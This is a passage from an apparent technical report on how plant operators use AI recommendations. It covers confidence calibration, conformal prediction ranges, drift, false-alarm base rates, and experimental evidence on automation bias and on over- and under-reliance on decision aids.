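|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 90% |

Recommendations scored 90% are right 90% of the time, but those scored 70% are right only 50% of the time. Engineers summarise these gaps with the expected calibration error, which is their average weighted by the number of cases at each score. Here it is (50 × 20 + 100 × 0) ÷ 150, or 6.7 percentage points. Engineers can also correct the display to show 50% instead of 70%.

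A score can be well calibrated without being useful. If the assistant had given every diagnosis a confidence of 77%, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated, because 115 of the 150 diagnoses were right, but the scores would not have helped the operator decide which ones to check.

A neural network's raw scores often look like probabilities only because its last step scales them to add up to 100%. Hullman and colleagues point out that this scaling does nothing to make the scores match reality.

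Improving a model in one respect can worsen its calibration. *Robust Baselines and Probability Calibration for TPM-Oriented Predictive Maintenance* (Dale Luche, Goussain and de Freitas, 2026) tests machine failure prediction on a synthetic dataset of 10,000 observations, about 3.5% of which are failures. Adding artificial failure examples to a neural network's training data raised the share of failures it detected from 53% to 83%, but also raised its calibration error from 1.0 to 4.2 percentage points, more than the failure rate itself. A planner who multiplied the network's scores by the cost of a breakdown could badly misjudge the risk.

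### Conformal prediction

For a forecast, a range is often more useful than a percentage. Conformal prediction sets the width of the range from the model's past errors, and it works with any kind of model. For the reactor's temperature forecast, the steps are:

1. Collect past cases that nobody used to train the model, say 99 earlier increases in water flow.
2. For each one, calculate how far the predicted temperature after 12 minutes was from the measured one.
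3. Choose an acceptable failure rate *α*, here 10%, and sort the *n* errors from smallest to largest. The threshold is the error in position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.9 × 100, so the 90th smallest error. Suppose it is 1.5 °C.
4. Show each new forecast as a range of 1.5 °C either side of the prediction.

If *Y* is the true result and *C*(*X*) is the range calculated from the inputs *X*, the method guarantees that:

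P(*Y* is in *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*

If the new case comes from the same conditions as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

For a diagnosis, the same method produces a list, such as "fouling or stronger feed". The list would alert the operator to a second possibility, but Hullman and colleagues note that it doesn't show how credible each item is.

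Stricter guarantees need more data, because the position in step 3 can't be higher than the number of cases. A 90% range needs at least nine past cases. Burger (2025), in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, suggests a failure rate of 0.27% to match the usual limits on factory control charts, which requires at least 370 past cases.

The guarantee holds only on average. Suppose 80% of flow increases happen with clean tubes, and the range contains the true temperature in 98% of those cases but in only 58% of the cases with dirty tubes. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, which matches the guarantee. But if the assistant is right that the tubes are dirty today, the relevant coverage is 58%. Engineers can calculate a separate threshold for dirty tubes if they have enough past cases of that kind.

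### When the process changes

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping old and new cases would make no statistical difference. A new feed supplier or a repaired pump can break this assumption. Engineers use the term drift for changes over time that make a model less accurate than it was in testing.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured how changes in the data affected conformal prediction on eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting the shipping conditions of an order. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, set the thresholds on data from the next six months, and tested them on later data from the COVID-19 pandemic. The target was 90% coverage, meaning that a model's list of possible answers should include the correct one 90% of the time. Coverage fell to between 12% and 22% on three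 tasks but stayed near 100% on another. In the worst cases, the lists became shorter as they became less accurate, which made the models look more certain.

Two of those three models relied mainly on the sales document's ID number, which was of little use for new documents. Across 16 tasks from several fields, coverage tended to fall furthest when a single input had a large share of the SHAP weight, though this pattern didn't hold for neural networks. Engineers can calculate that share before a model goes into service.

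Lee also tested two remedies, adapting the thresholds after each miss and retraining every three months. Adapting the thresholds restored much of the coverage, but on one task the lists then contained at least 74% of the 459 possible answers. Retraining helped on one task and did almost nothing on another.

The most direct way to detect drift is to track the model's errors, but engineers have to wait for outcomes to do that. In the meantime, they can watch the inputs. Burger proposes charting how unusual the plant's current state is, measured as the share of past normal states that were at least as unusual. The chart signals a problem if that share falls below a limit such as 1%. With one check a minute, a 1% limit produces about 14 false signals a day, so a plant would need a stricter limit or less frequent checks. Burger also suggests plotting the width of the forecast range, if the method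 adapts it to current conditions, because a sudden widening suggests that conditions are unlike those in the model's training data.

Engineers can also monitor a model's outputs. CISA's example is a control chart of the downtime that a maintenance model predicts. If the prediction jumps from two hours a week to ten, someone should find out whether the machines or the model changed.

None of these signals measures how much harm the drift has done. In Lee's study, standard detectors flagged all eight tasks, including the one whose coverage had barely changed.

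### Why most warnings of rare failures are false

Suppose a model monitors a pump for 1,000 periods, 10 of which precede a failure. The model flags 90% of those 10 periods and gives false alarms in 5% of the rest.

| | Failure follows | No failure follows |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | about 50 |
| No warning | 1 | about 940 |

Only about 15% of the warnings are right. In general, with *b* as the share of periods that precede a failure (the base rate), *r* as the share of those the model catches, and *f* as its false alarm rate in the others:

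share of warnings that are right = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)) = 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 15%

A supplier could truthfully advertise this model as 95% accurate, even though software that never gave a warning would be 99% accurate. CISA advises plants to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives, which would show that the accuracy figure is misleading.

Dale Luche and colleagues got a similar result from their neural network. When they lowered its threshold until it caught 90% of failures, it gave 306 correct warnings and 1,196 false ones, so about 20% of its warnings were correct.

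Such warnings can still be worth having. If an inspection costs €200 and a failure costs €10,000, checking all 59 warnings costs €11,800 and could save up to €90,000. A cheap second check makes the warnings much more reliable. If a technician's vibration meter detects 90% of damaged pumps and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones, about 8 true warnings and 2.5 false ones would remain, so 77% of the remaining warnings would be right. This works only if the meter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

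Software can also grade its warnings by how likely they are to be right. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk cite research suggesting that three-level alarms could reduce the problems people have with yes-or-no alarms (*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*).

### Back-testing and trial running

Back-testing means running a model on old data and comparing its output with what happened. It is quick, but the test can include information that the model wouldn't have had at the time, such as a maintenance code that planners enter only after a breakdown. Test data can also influence how the model is tuned. To prevent this, Dale Luche and colleagues divided their data into ten parts, held back each part in turn, and did all the tuning on the other nine. With plant data, engineers should also test on a later period than they trained on. Otherwise a reading from 14:05 may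 be in the training data and an almost identical one from 14:06 in the test.

When failures are rare, there are too few to measure precisely how often a model catches them. If a model catches 9 out of 10 failures, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

In trial running, or shadow mode, the model gives advice on live data and engineers record it, but nobody acts on it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a trial outside industry in which a model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness while a rental assistance scheme kept choosing recipients in its usual way. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, in line with the accuracy of about 20% that the researchers expected.

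Trial running can test predictions and diagnoses, but not the effect of an action that nobody takes. If the AI recommends raising the flow to 46 and the operator leaves it at 40, the forecast for 46 remains untested. Testing it requires cautious trials on the real plant, such as those at ENEOS Materials.

### When acting on a warning removes the evidence

Once staff begin to act on warnings, the record becomes much harder to interpret, because a bearing that a planner has replaced can no longer fail. The model's measured accuracy will be too high if all such warnings count as successes, and too low if they all count as false alarms. Retraining on these records can make the model worse. If staff always made a repair after heavy vibration, the model may learn that the vibration is harmless.

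Tinga (2025), in *Practical Application of Predictive Maintenance*, considers the shortage of failure data a major reason companies use so few of the published methods. Maintenance prevents failures, so better-maintained plants have fewer examples of them. According to Tinga, this shortage is the main reason researchers have developed and tested about 95% of published methods on artificial benchmark data.

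The simplest remedy is to have an expert inspect every part the crew removes. If 12 of 20 replaced bearings were damaged, the plant knows that at least 8 replacements were premature, but it can't tell from the inspection when the damaged ones would have failed.

To learn that, a plant has to let some parts run until they fail. The Dutch Ministry of Defence is doing this with fuel injectors on a fleet of diesel engines. Each engine has several injectors, so it keeps working if one fails, and spares are nearby. Extra sensors record the readings that precede each failure. Tinga suggests starting with the parts that have run longest, since their failures provide information before the rest of the fleet reaches the same age.

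A plant with standby pumps could go further and choose at random which warnings to act on immediately and which to leave for 30 days. If a planner chose instead, they would probably delay work on the pumps that looked healthiest, and the model would then seem to give too many false alarms. Medical researchers call a group handled without the model's influence a hold-out set. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains that the approach raises ethical problems with patients but may be easy where nobody's well-being depends on the prediction. A plant might therefore use it for a spare water pump, but not for a pump that prevents a reactor from overheating.

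The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also describes ways to monitor models when hold-out sets are impractical, but one of them works only if researchers can separate the model's causal effect from everything else. A plant that changes its maintenance schedule and its model in the same month will struggle to tell their effects apart.

### Do these numbers improve people's decisions?

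The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from outside industry. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment in which users judged plates of food, they performed better when they saw the AI's confidence. Showing them the AI's performance had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

Knowing an AI's past accuracy doesn't ensure that people use it well. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8% of the time. If the AI did as well on these questions as it had before, they would have done far better by always following it. People who were more confident at first were less likely to switch to the AI's answer. Judged by expected accuracy, many of them relied too much on their own judgment.

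The study closest to industrial planning is *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026). Experts in it felt less confident in their decisions when the forecast included its uncertainty. Adding the forecast's past performance made no clear difference to their confidence or trust. Confidence in this study was unrelated to how well people did the task, so the drop isn't necessarily a bad result, and a plant would need more reason to choose a display than that operators feel more confident with it.

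People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated score if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people use only an AI's confidence score to judge whether it was right. They were told the correct answer immediately after each of 50 trials.

| AI's confidence score | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
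| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that a high score meant a probable error | 42% | 69% |

44% of people never learned to use the reversed score properly. The other results are encouraging, but 50 immediate answers is much more feedback than most plant staff get. A maintenance planner may wait years for 50 outcomes, and will never learn many of them because someone acted on the warning.

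People may also stop adjusting their trust in a system too soon. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the automation's initial reliability affected people's trust, but their trust did not follow later changes, even with immediate feedback. Operators who formed their opinion of a model in its first month may therefore be slow to notice drift.

The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* concludes that confidence signals support good decisions when they match the system's real accuracy and otherwise lead to over-reliance or lost trust. It is therefore sensible to display a score only after calibrating it on the plant's own data.

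### Confidence stated by language models

A language model will usually give a number when asked how sure it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested these numbers for 15 leading models using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence scores 0.95², or about 0.90, while one given with 50% confidence scores 0.25. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than random guesses with suitably low confidence would have.

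In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard questions, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This pattern is a problem for plants because operators are most likely to want help with hard questions.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that six models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if a user had written it made the confidence scores more accurate. A supplier could build that into an assistant, but a plant would still have to compare the scores with results on its own questions. Even if the assistant reports 95% confidence that the pump can deliver 50 cubic metres an hour, the operator should check the repair report.

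### What the scores add at the hot reactor

Suppose an AI assistant diagnoses fouling in a reactor with 90% confidence. Even if maintenance records show that diagnoses with this score are right 90% of the time overall, they may be right only half the time when a new batch of feed has just arrived. The model has no data on the feed, so its score doesn't drop on those days. If the screen shows the assistant's accuracy for those days separately, an operator who knows that new feed arrived this morning can see that the diagnosis needs checking.

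Operators cannot use the confidence score to detect the drifted thermometer. A reading that is 4 °C too high makes fouling look more likely, so the error may raise the score. The temperature range is also based on this false reading. A chart of unusual plant states might reveal the problem if its data include readings from the second thermometer.

The range is more useful for judging the predicted effect of the extra water, but only if it comes from past cases with dirty tubes. Those cases might give a range of 3 °C, so the operator would know that the reactor could still be 2 °C too hot after 12 minutes. The 1.5 °C range, which comes mostly from cases with clean tubes, would wrongly exclude that result.

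Neither number reflects the pump's limit or the neighbouring unit's need for water. The 90% is the chance that the tubes are dirty, but an operator who sees only "confidence: 90%" beside the recommended flow could easily read it as the chance that 46 cubic metres an hour is a good setting.

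## Accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones

A check protects a plant only if someone makes it and acts on the result. At the hot reactor, reading the second thermometer would show that the first had drifted, but an operator who has seen the assistant be right all month may not bother. Another operator, annoyed by earlier false alarms, may reject a correct diagnosis of fouling without checking it. Psychologists studied both mistakes long before plants adopted machine learning, mainly in people using alarms, autopilots and diagnostic software.

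### Complacency, automation bias and the errors they cause

Complacency means monitoring or checking an automated system too little. A typical example is a pilot who relies on the autopilot so heavily that they stop watching it. Automation bias means letting an aid's output replace one's own search for information, and it can cause two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice, such as adding cooling water because of a false diagnosis of fouling. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no warning. The operator at Texas City made an omission error, with no AI involved, by taking the silence of a jammed alarm as confirmation that the level was safe.

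Researchers use these terms in slightly different ways. Parasuraman and Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute both kinds of error to automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. For an operator, the kind of error matters more than the label, because avoiding commission errors requires checking the assistant's messages, while avoiding omission errors requires continuing to watch the plant when there are no messages.

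Operators can also accept the same wrong recommendation for different reasons. Suppose the reactor's thermometer has drifted, and operators on three shifts all accept the mistaken advice to raise the water flow. The night operator never checks the second thermometer. The morning operator checks it, sees that it reads 4 °C lower, and decides that it must be the faulty one. The afternoon operator can't check it because the console has no access to its reading.

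In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call the night operator's mistake weak automation bias, which they associate with negligence. Strong automation bias means following the system despite knowing the evidence against it, and they object to it because people hand over their own judgement. On their account, the afternoon operator isn't biased, because contrary evidence wasn't available. They also don't count errors that people make under an unreasonable workload as automation bias.

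The morning operator is the hardest to classify because it depends on why they doubt the second thermometer. Doubting it is sensible if it has already failed twice this year, but it is strong automation bias if their only reason is that the reading conflicts with the assistant's output.

### The Berlin experiments

To tell these causes apart, researchers need to know what people looked at before they decided. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology recorded this using a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, which automatically controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Sometimes a valve blocks or leaks, or a sensor fails. Participants have to identify the fault, order the right repair, and keep the affected part under control for the 60 seconds the repair takes. They also have to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon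 that appears at random.

An automated aid raised the alarm and named the fault. Each tank level, flow and trend chart stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out which readings each diagnosis required, usually two to four, so they could calculate from the log how much of the needed evidence each participant had opened.

The participants were engineering students, who first spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong and told them to check it. After several correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one.

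*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 students, one of whom was excluded for not following instructions. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two larger experiments. The first had 56 students, 14 of whom worked without the aid. The second had 88, whom *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already described.

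| Experiment | People using the aid | Needed readings opened while the aid was right | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened every needed reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 23 | 60% | 17 (74%) | About 3 |
| 2012, first | 42 | 93.5% | 18 (43%) | 11 |
| 2012, second | 88 | 92% to 97% | 11 (12.5%) | 5 |

The 2008 score covered all readings relevant to a diagnosis, while the 2012 scores covered only the strictly necessary ones. This difference in scoring may explain part of the gap between 60% and 93.5%.

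In the 2008 experiment, students missed the aid's error mainly because they did not check the readings. While the aid was still reliable, students who later caught its error opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it. An operator's checking habits during routine work may therefore indicate how well they will catch the assistant's errors.

In the first 2012 experiment, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly without the aid. The fault was therefore not too hard to diagnose, and the aid's wrong answer must have misled most of the 18 people who followed it.

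### Looking without seeing

Across the three experiments, 46 people followed a wrong diagnosis, and about 19 of them had opened every reading they needed to reject it. In the first 2012 experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that people who caught the error spent longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer on them than they did during ordinary faults.

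In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each person had decided and asked what they had seen. Of the five people who had opened all the readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis, four could not report them correctly. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much lower. Only one of the 11 people who followed the aid knew all the contrary evidence, and he gave no clear reason for his decision. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, 73 could recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

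Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people keep checking but stop paying attention to the results. Four people are little evidence, and someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may misremember a reading as fitting it. But the reading times in the first experiment also suggest inattention, and memory can't have affected those.

A plant that requires operators to open the second thermometer's trend before they approve a change could therefore have a log showing that they opened it every time, even if they rarely used it to check the recommendation.

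Students in these experiments rarely explained the evidence away, but they knew what each reading meant, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Evidence in a plant is usually more ambiguous. The crew at Texas City, for example, blamed the tower's rising pressure on overheating.

Questionnaire studies suggest that people don't automatically prefer a computer to an instrument. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes three in which students read that a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and how reliable each was. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), they averaged 0.04. They leaned towards whichever source recommended shutting the reactor down, especially when a missed problem could release radioactivity. These results support the view that people mostly don't look for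 contrary evidence or don't take it in, and seldom dismiss it once they have noticed it. But the students were told about the disagreement and had nothing else to do, which is rarely true of operators.

### The aid still reduced errors

These results don't show that people would be better off without an aid. In the first 2012 experiment, the students working by hand got about 91% of the 18 ordinary faults right during the middle part of the session, while those with the aid got nearly all of them right. Adding the fault that the aid misdiagnosed:

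- By hand: 18 × 9% + 1/14 ≈ 1.7 errors per person
- With the aid: about 0 + 18/42 ≈ 0.4 errors per person

The aid removed about three-quarters of the errors, but it made the remaining ones coincide. People working without the aid make different mistakes at different times, whereas one wrong diagnosis from the aid misled more than 40% of its users. In a plant with several identical reactors, every control room could receive the same wrong advice on the same day.

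Skitka found a similar trade-off in a simulated flight task with 80 students. Students with a monitoring aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But they missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.2. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the rare failures cause.

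The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate. Overestimating the aid's accuracy does not explain this, because they thought about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%.

### How much the aid does

The first 2012 experiment compared three versions of the aid. One only diagnosed the fault, one also listed the actions to take, and one carried out those actions once the participant confirmed. The wrong diagnosis misled 6, 7 and 5 people in these groups, respectively, out of 14 in each. Groups this small could reveal only a very large difference.

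Participants with the most automated aid took about 21 seconds to order the right repair, compared with about 28 for the other two groups. To confirm the most complex diagnoses, participants had to change something in the system and watch the response. The group with the most automated aid, which did everything else for them, skipped more of these laborious checks. When the researchers took the aid away, this group was no better at keeping the oxygen level in range than at the start, while the others had improved.

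All three groups checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. They opened 97.6% of the needed readings for simple faults, but completed only 91.1% of the checks for the most complex ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's suggestions on a data-labelling task. They were less likely to correct an error when it took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

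Other studies that Manzey and colleagues summarise differ on the effect of more automation. In a flight simulator, pilots did worse with a wrong aid than with none, and worse still when the aid recommended an action as well as naming the type of icing. In another experiment, people checked longer when the aid would act unless they vetoed it, though the fixed time allowed for the veto may explain that. Plant managers therefore can't assume that operators will check a diagnosis more carefully just because the assistant leaves the choice of action to them.

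### What experience of a failure teaches

The 2008 experiment also tested training. Half the students practised with an aid that missed two of ten faults. The others heard that the aid might fail, but it caught all ten faults during their practice. In the main session, the aid missed two faults and then gave its wrong diagnosis.

| | Only warned | Had experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
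| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The students who had experienced missed faults in training watched the system more closely and were far more likely to notice the first fault that the aid missed. When the aid missed a second fault, the other students were almost as likely to notice it. But the training made no difference to how thoroughly students checked the aid's diagnoses, and the two groups followed the wrong diagnosis about equally often.

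Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment at the same laboratory with the opposite result. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn which function of an aid is unreliable without starting to doubt its other functions. That is reasonable, since a system can be good at one task and poor at another. But it means that an operator who once saw the reactor assistant miss a hot spell may watch the temperature closely for months and still accept every diagnosis of fouling.

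In the second 2012 experiment, half of the 88 students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start. All 88 then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one.

| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 right diagnoses | After 20 right diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

The earlier failure clearly affected how many of the needed readings students opened, while the number of right diagnoses had no clear effect. In the groups that worked longer, students who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the needed readings, compared with 92.0% for the rest, and did not take measurably longer to decide.

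Their stated trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and then rose slowly over the next 20 correct diagnoses, while their checking stayed nearly complete. A survey of how much operators trust an assistant is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they check it.

In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin results fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the 44 students who had experienced an earlier failure still followed the wrong diagnosis. In another of Skitka's experiments, a second crew member and an on-screen reminder to verify made no clear difference. The Berlin researchers also did not test how long the benefit of experiencing a failure lasts. The final error came at most about two hours after the first, whereas an operator might go a year between failures.

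### Are experienced operators different?

Laboratory studies with paid students may exaggerate automation bias because the students have little to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their own jobs.

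Wrong recommendations can mislead experts too. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots using it shut down that engine, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In a 2023 study of mammograms, wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate.

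Plant operators know their equipment better than students know a simulated spacecraft, and they have more reason to care. But they may also have seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row, which no laboratory session can reproduce. The Berlin rates therefore cannot be used to predict how often operators will accept wrong advice, especially since they range from 12.5% to 74% for much the same task. The causes that the researchers distinguished are more likely to apply to plant operators.

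### Rejecting right advice

Under-reliance, or rejecting right recommendations, gets less attention than accepting wrong ones, partly because it rarely causes a dramatic failure. But it can be the larger problem, as it was for the Siemens inspectors who saw only a score and each overruled about 13 correct outputs. A plant that measures only one of these mistakes can easily make the other worse.

| How the operator decides | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Right diagnoses rejected |
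|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects every other diagnosis without looking | 5 | 45 |
| Compares the cooling water temperatures first | 2 | 5 |

Counting only the wrong diagnoses accepted makes the operator who rejects every other diagnosis look twice as good as the one who accepts everything, because it leaves out the right diagnoses rejected. This operator avoids accepting 5 wrong diagnoses but rejects 45 right ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong diagnosis does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The operator who checks makes fewer errors of both kinds than the one who rejects every other diagnosis, and so does better however much harm each kind of error does.

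False alarms are a common reason for neglecting automation, according to Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). They often arise because designers ignore how rare the problem is when they set the alarm's sensitivity. In the earlier pump example, a technician who followed every warning would find a healthy pump about five times out of six. Skipping the next inspection would be understandable but unwise, since the inspections were still worth their cost.

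People can also turn against a system after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than they do, which researchers call algorithm aversion. This complicates the lesson from Berlin, because a failure that leads one operator to check the assistant may lead another to ignore it. The simulation was unlikely to show this effect because its participants could check almost any diagnosis within half a minute, while operators who can't check must rely on how much they trust the assistant.

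### When overriding the software helps

Some overrides are improvements. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), a paper on how software should advise people who don't always follow its advice, summarises a field study in which an algorithm told warehouse workers which size of box to use for each order. The algorithm didn't account for items that fold or compress, so workers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended. When workers chose larger boxes instead, the researchers suspected that they wanted to save themselves effort, at the expense of time and cost.

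The same paper describes a study of shops, which concluded that giving store managers discretion may raise profits because they know things the software doesn't. In a field experiment at a car parts retailer, merchants could override demand forecasts, and the effect was positive in some cases and negative in others.

The packing study suggests looking at why plant operators override recommendations. An operator who rejects a fouling diagnosis because new feed arrived this morning is using a fact the software lacks, like the worker who folds a coat into a smaller box. An operator who leaves the flow at 40 because every change requires a form is more like the worker who reaches for a bigger box. The log shows an override in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing the operator's reason.

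Packing is also unusually easy to judge. Once the order fits into the smaller box, anyone can see that the recommendation was wasteful. But when an operator keeps the flow at 40 instead of the recommended 46, nobody finds out what would have happened at 46. A plant can compare the results of overrides with similar cases in which the operator accepted the advice, but there may be few of these because operators tend to intervene when something is unusual.

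### Relying on generated text

In the Berlin simulation, participants either accepted a diagnosis or rejected it. A language-model assistant might instead draft a twelve-step restart plan, and the operator might keep nine steps, rewrite two and delete one. It is then much less clear what counts as relying on the assistant.

Researchers have several ways to measure reliance on simpler advice. They can count how often a person's final answer agrees with the AI's, or how often people switch to the AI's answer after giving a different one. For numbers, they often use the weight of advice:

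weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If an operator would have set the flow to 42, sees a recommendation of 46 and enters 45, they have moved 3 of the 4 units towards the recommendation, giving it a weight of 75%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure of automation bias. It counts only cases where a person's first judgement was right and wrong AI output led them to change it, so it excludes mistakes they would have made alone.

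*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains why such measures break down with language models. A conversation has no single decision point, and the model may shape how someone frames a problem before they form a first answer. A long reply can be partly right, and the user may accept its conclusion but not its reasons, or the reverse. Many requests also have no agreed right answer to compare with.

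They propose several replacements. Researchers could measure how much of the AI's draft survives in the final text, track how a user's reliance changes over a conversation, record whether the user opens the sources, or plant errors and see who catches them.

The amount of an AI draft that operators keep seems to be a poor measure of their reliance on it in industrial plants. Changing "46" to "45" alters one character but protects the pump. An operator who rewrites every sentence but leaves "46" in place has relied completely on the AI for the part that matters. Deliberately inserting errors and recording what people open is more promising, and is essentially what the Berlin researchers did.

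Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, so that over-reliance means relying on the model and not achieving the desired result. At the hot reactor, judging too early could give the wrong answer, because accepting a false diagnosis of fouling could look like a success until the maintenance crew opened the exchanger. Ibrahim and colleagues do advise waiting days or weeks for the outcome where necessary.

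Over-reliance may remain a problem as models improve. Ibrahim and colleagues expect the remaining errors to become more convincing and therefore harder to detect. In the Berlin study, students checked more carefully after they had seen the aid fail, and users of a better assistant will see fewer failures. Fewer errors may still mean less total harm, as the comparison with diagnosis by hand showed, but the operator will be less likely to stop any particular one.

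### Why real cases are hard to find

Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 reports of harm from 2015 to 2025 in the public AI Incident Database. Three language models labelled each report, and it counted as over-reliance only if all three agreed that people had relied on AI without adequate checking or supervision. The number of such incidents rose as AI spread, and they remained a steady part of the total. The database can't show how often people over-rely on AI, because it contains only what someone noticed and reported.

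Lawyers once submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an earlier case, from the 2003 Iraq War, in which the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had acted on the system's automatic classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

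Ibrahim and colleagues accept that there is little evidence of harm from over-reliance on language models, and that the known cases are often isolated. They attribute this partly to the lack of good ways to measure it, and argue that the limited evidence doesn't show the problem is small.

Industrial losses are even less likely to become public. Anyone can read a court filing, and a destroyed aircraft leads to an inquiry, but a company has little reason to disclose that it wasted steam or scrapped a batch after following bad advice. The company may not even know that the advice was bad. If the operator accepts a false diagnosis of fouling and the temperature recovers, the record will look as if the assistant found a problem and the operator solved it. When the crew later finds clean tubes, the plant may attribute the cost to maintenance.

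Even after a serious accident, investigators might not be able to tell whether operators had relied too much on AI. The log would show that an operator accepted the recommendation, but not whether the operator could have checked it or tried to. To find that out, investigators would also need a record of which readings were available on the console at the time and which ones the operator opened.

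## Time, workload and knowledge of the plant

An operator who wants to check a recommendation may lack the time or knowledge to do it. Reading the two cooling water temperatures at the hot reactor takes less than a minute, but the readings mean little to someone who doesn't know that the water normally warms by 10 °C. An operator who has to deal with three other alarms first will also get the readings too late.

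Among other things, the operator needs situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of the process and where it is heading. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), a guide for accelerator control rooms, uses researcher Mica Endsley's division of situation awareness into perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. At the reactor, an operator might perceive that the temperature is 4 °C high, understand that this morning's new feed could be the cause, and anticipate more heat as more of that feed arrives. This operator has good reason to doubt a diagnosis of fouling as soon as it appears. A colleague who has spent the past hour on another unit would have to work all this out before judging the diagnosis.

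### Alarms compete with checks

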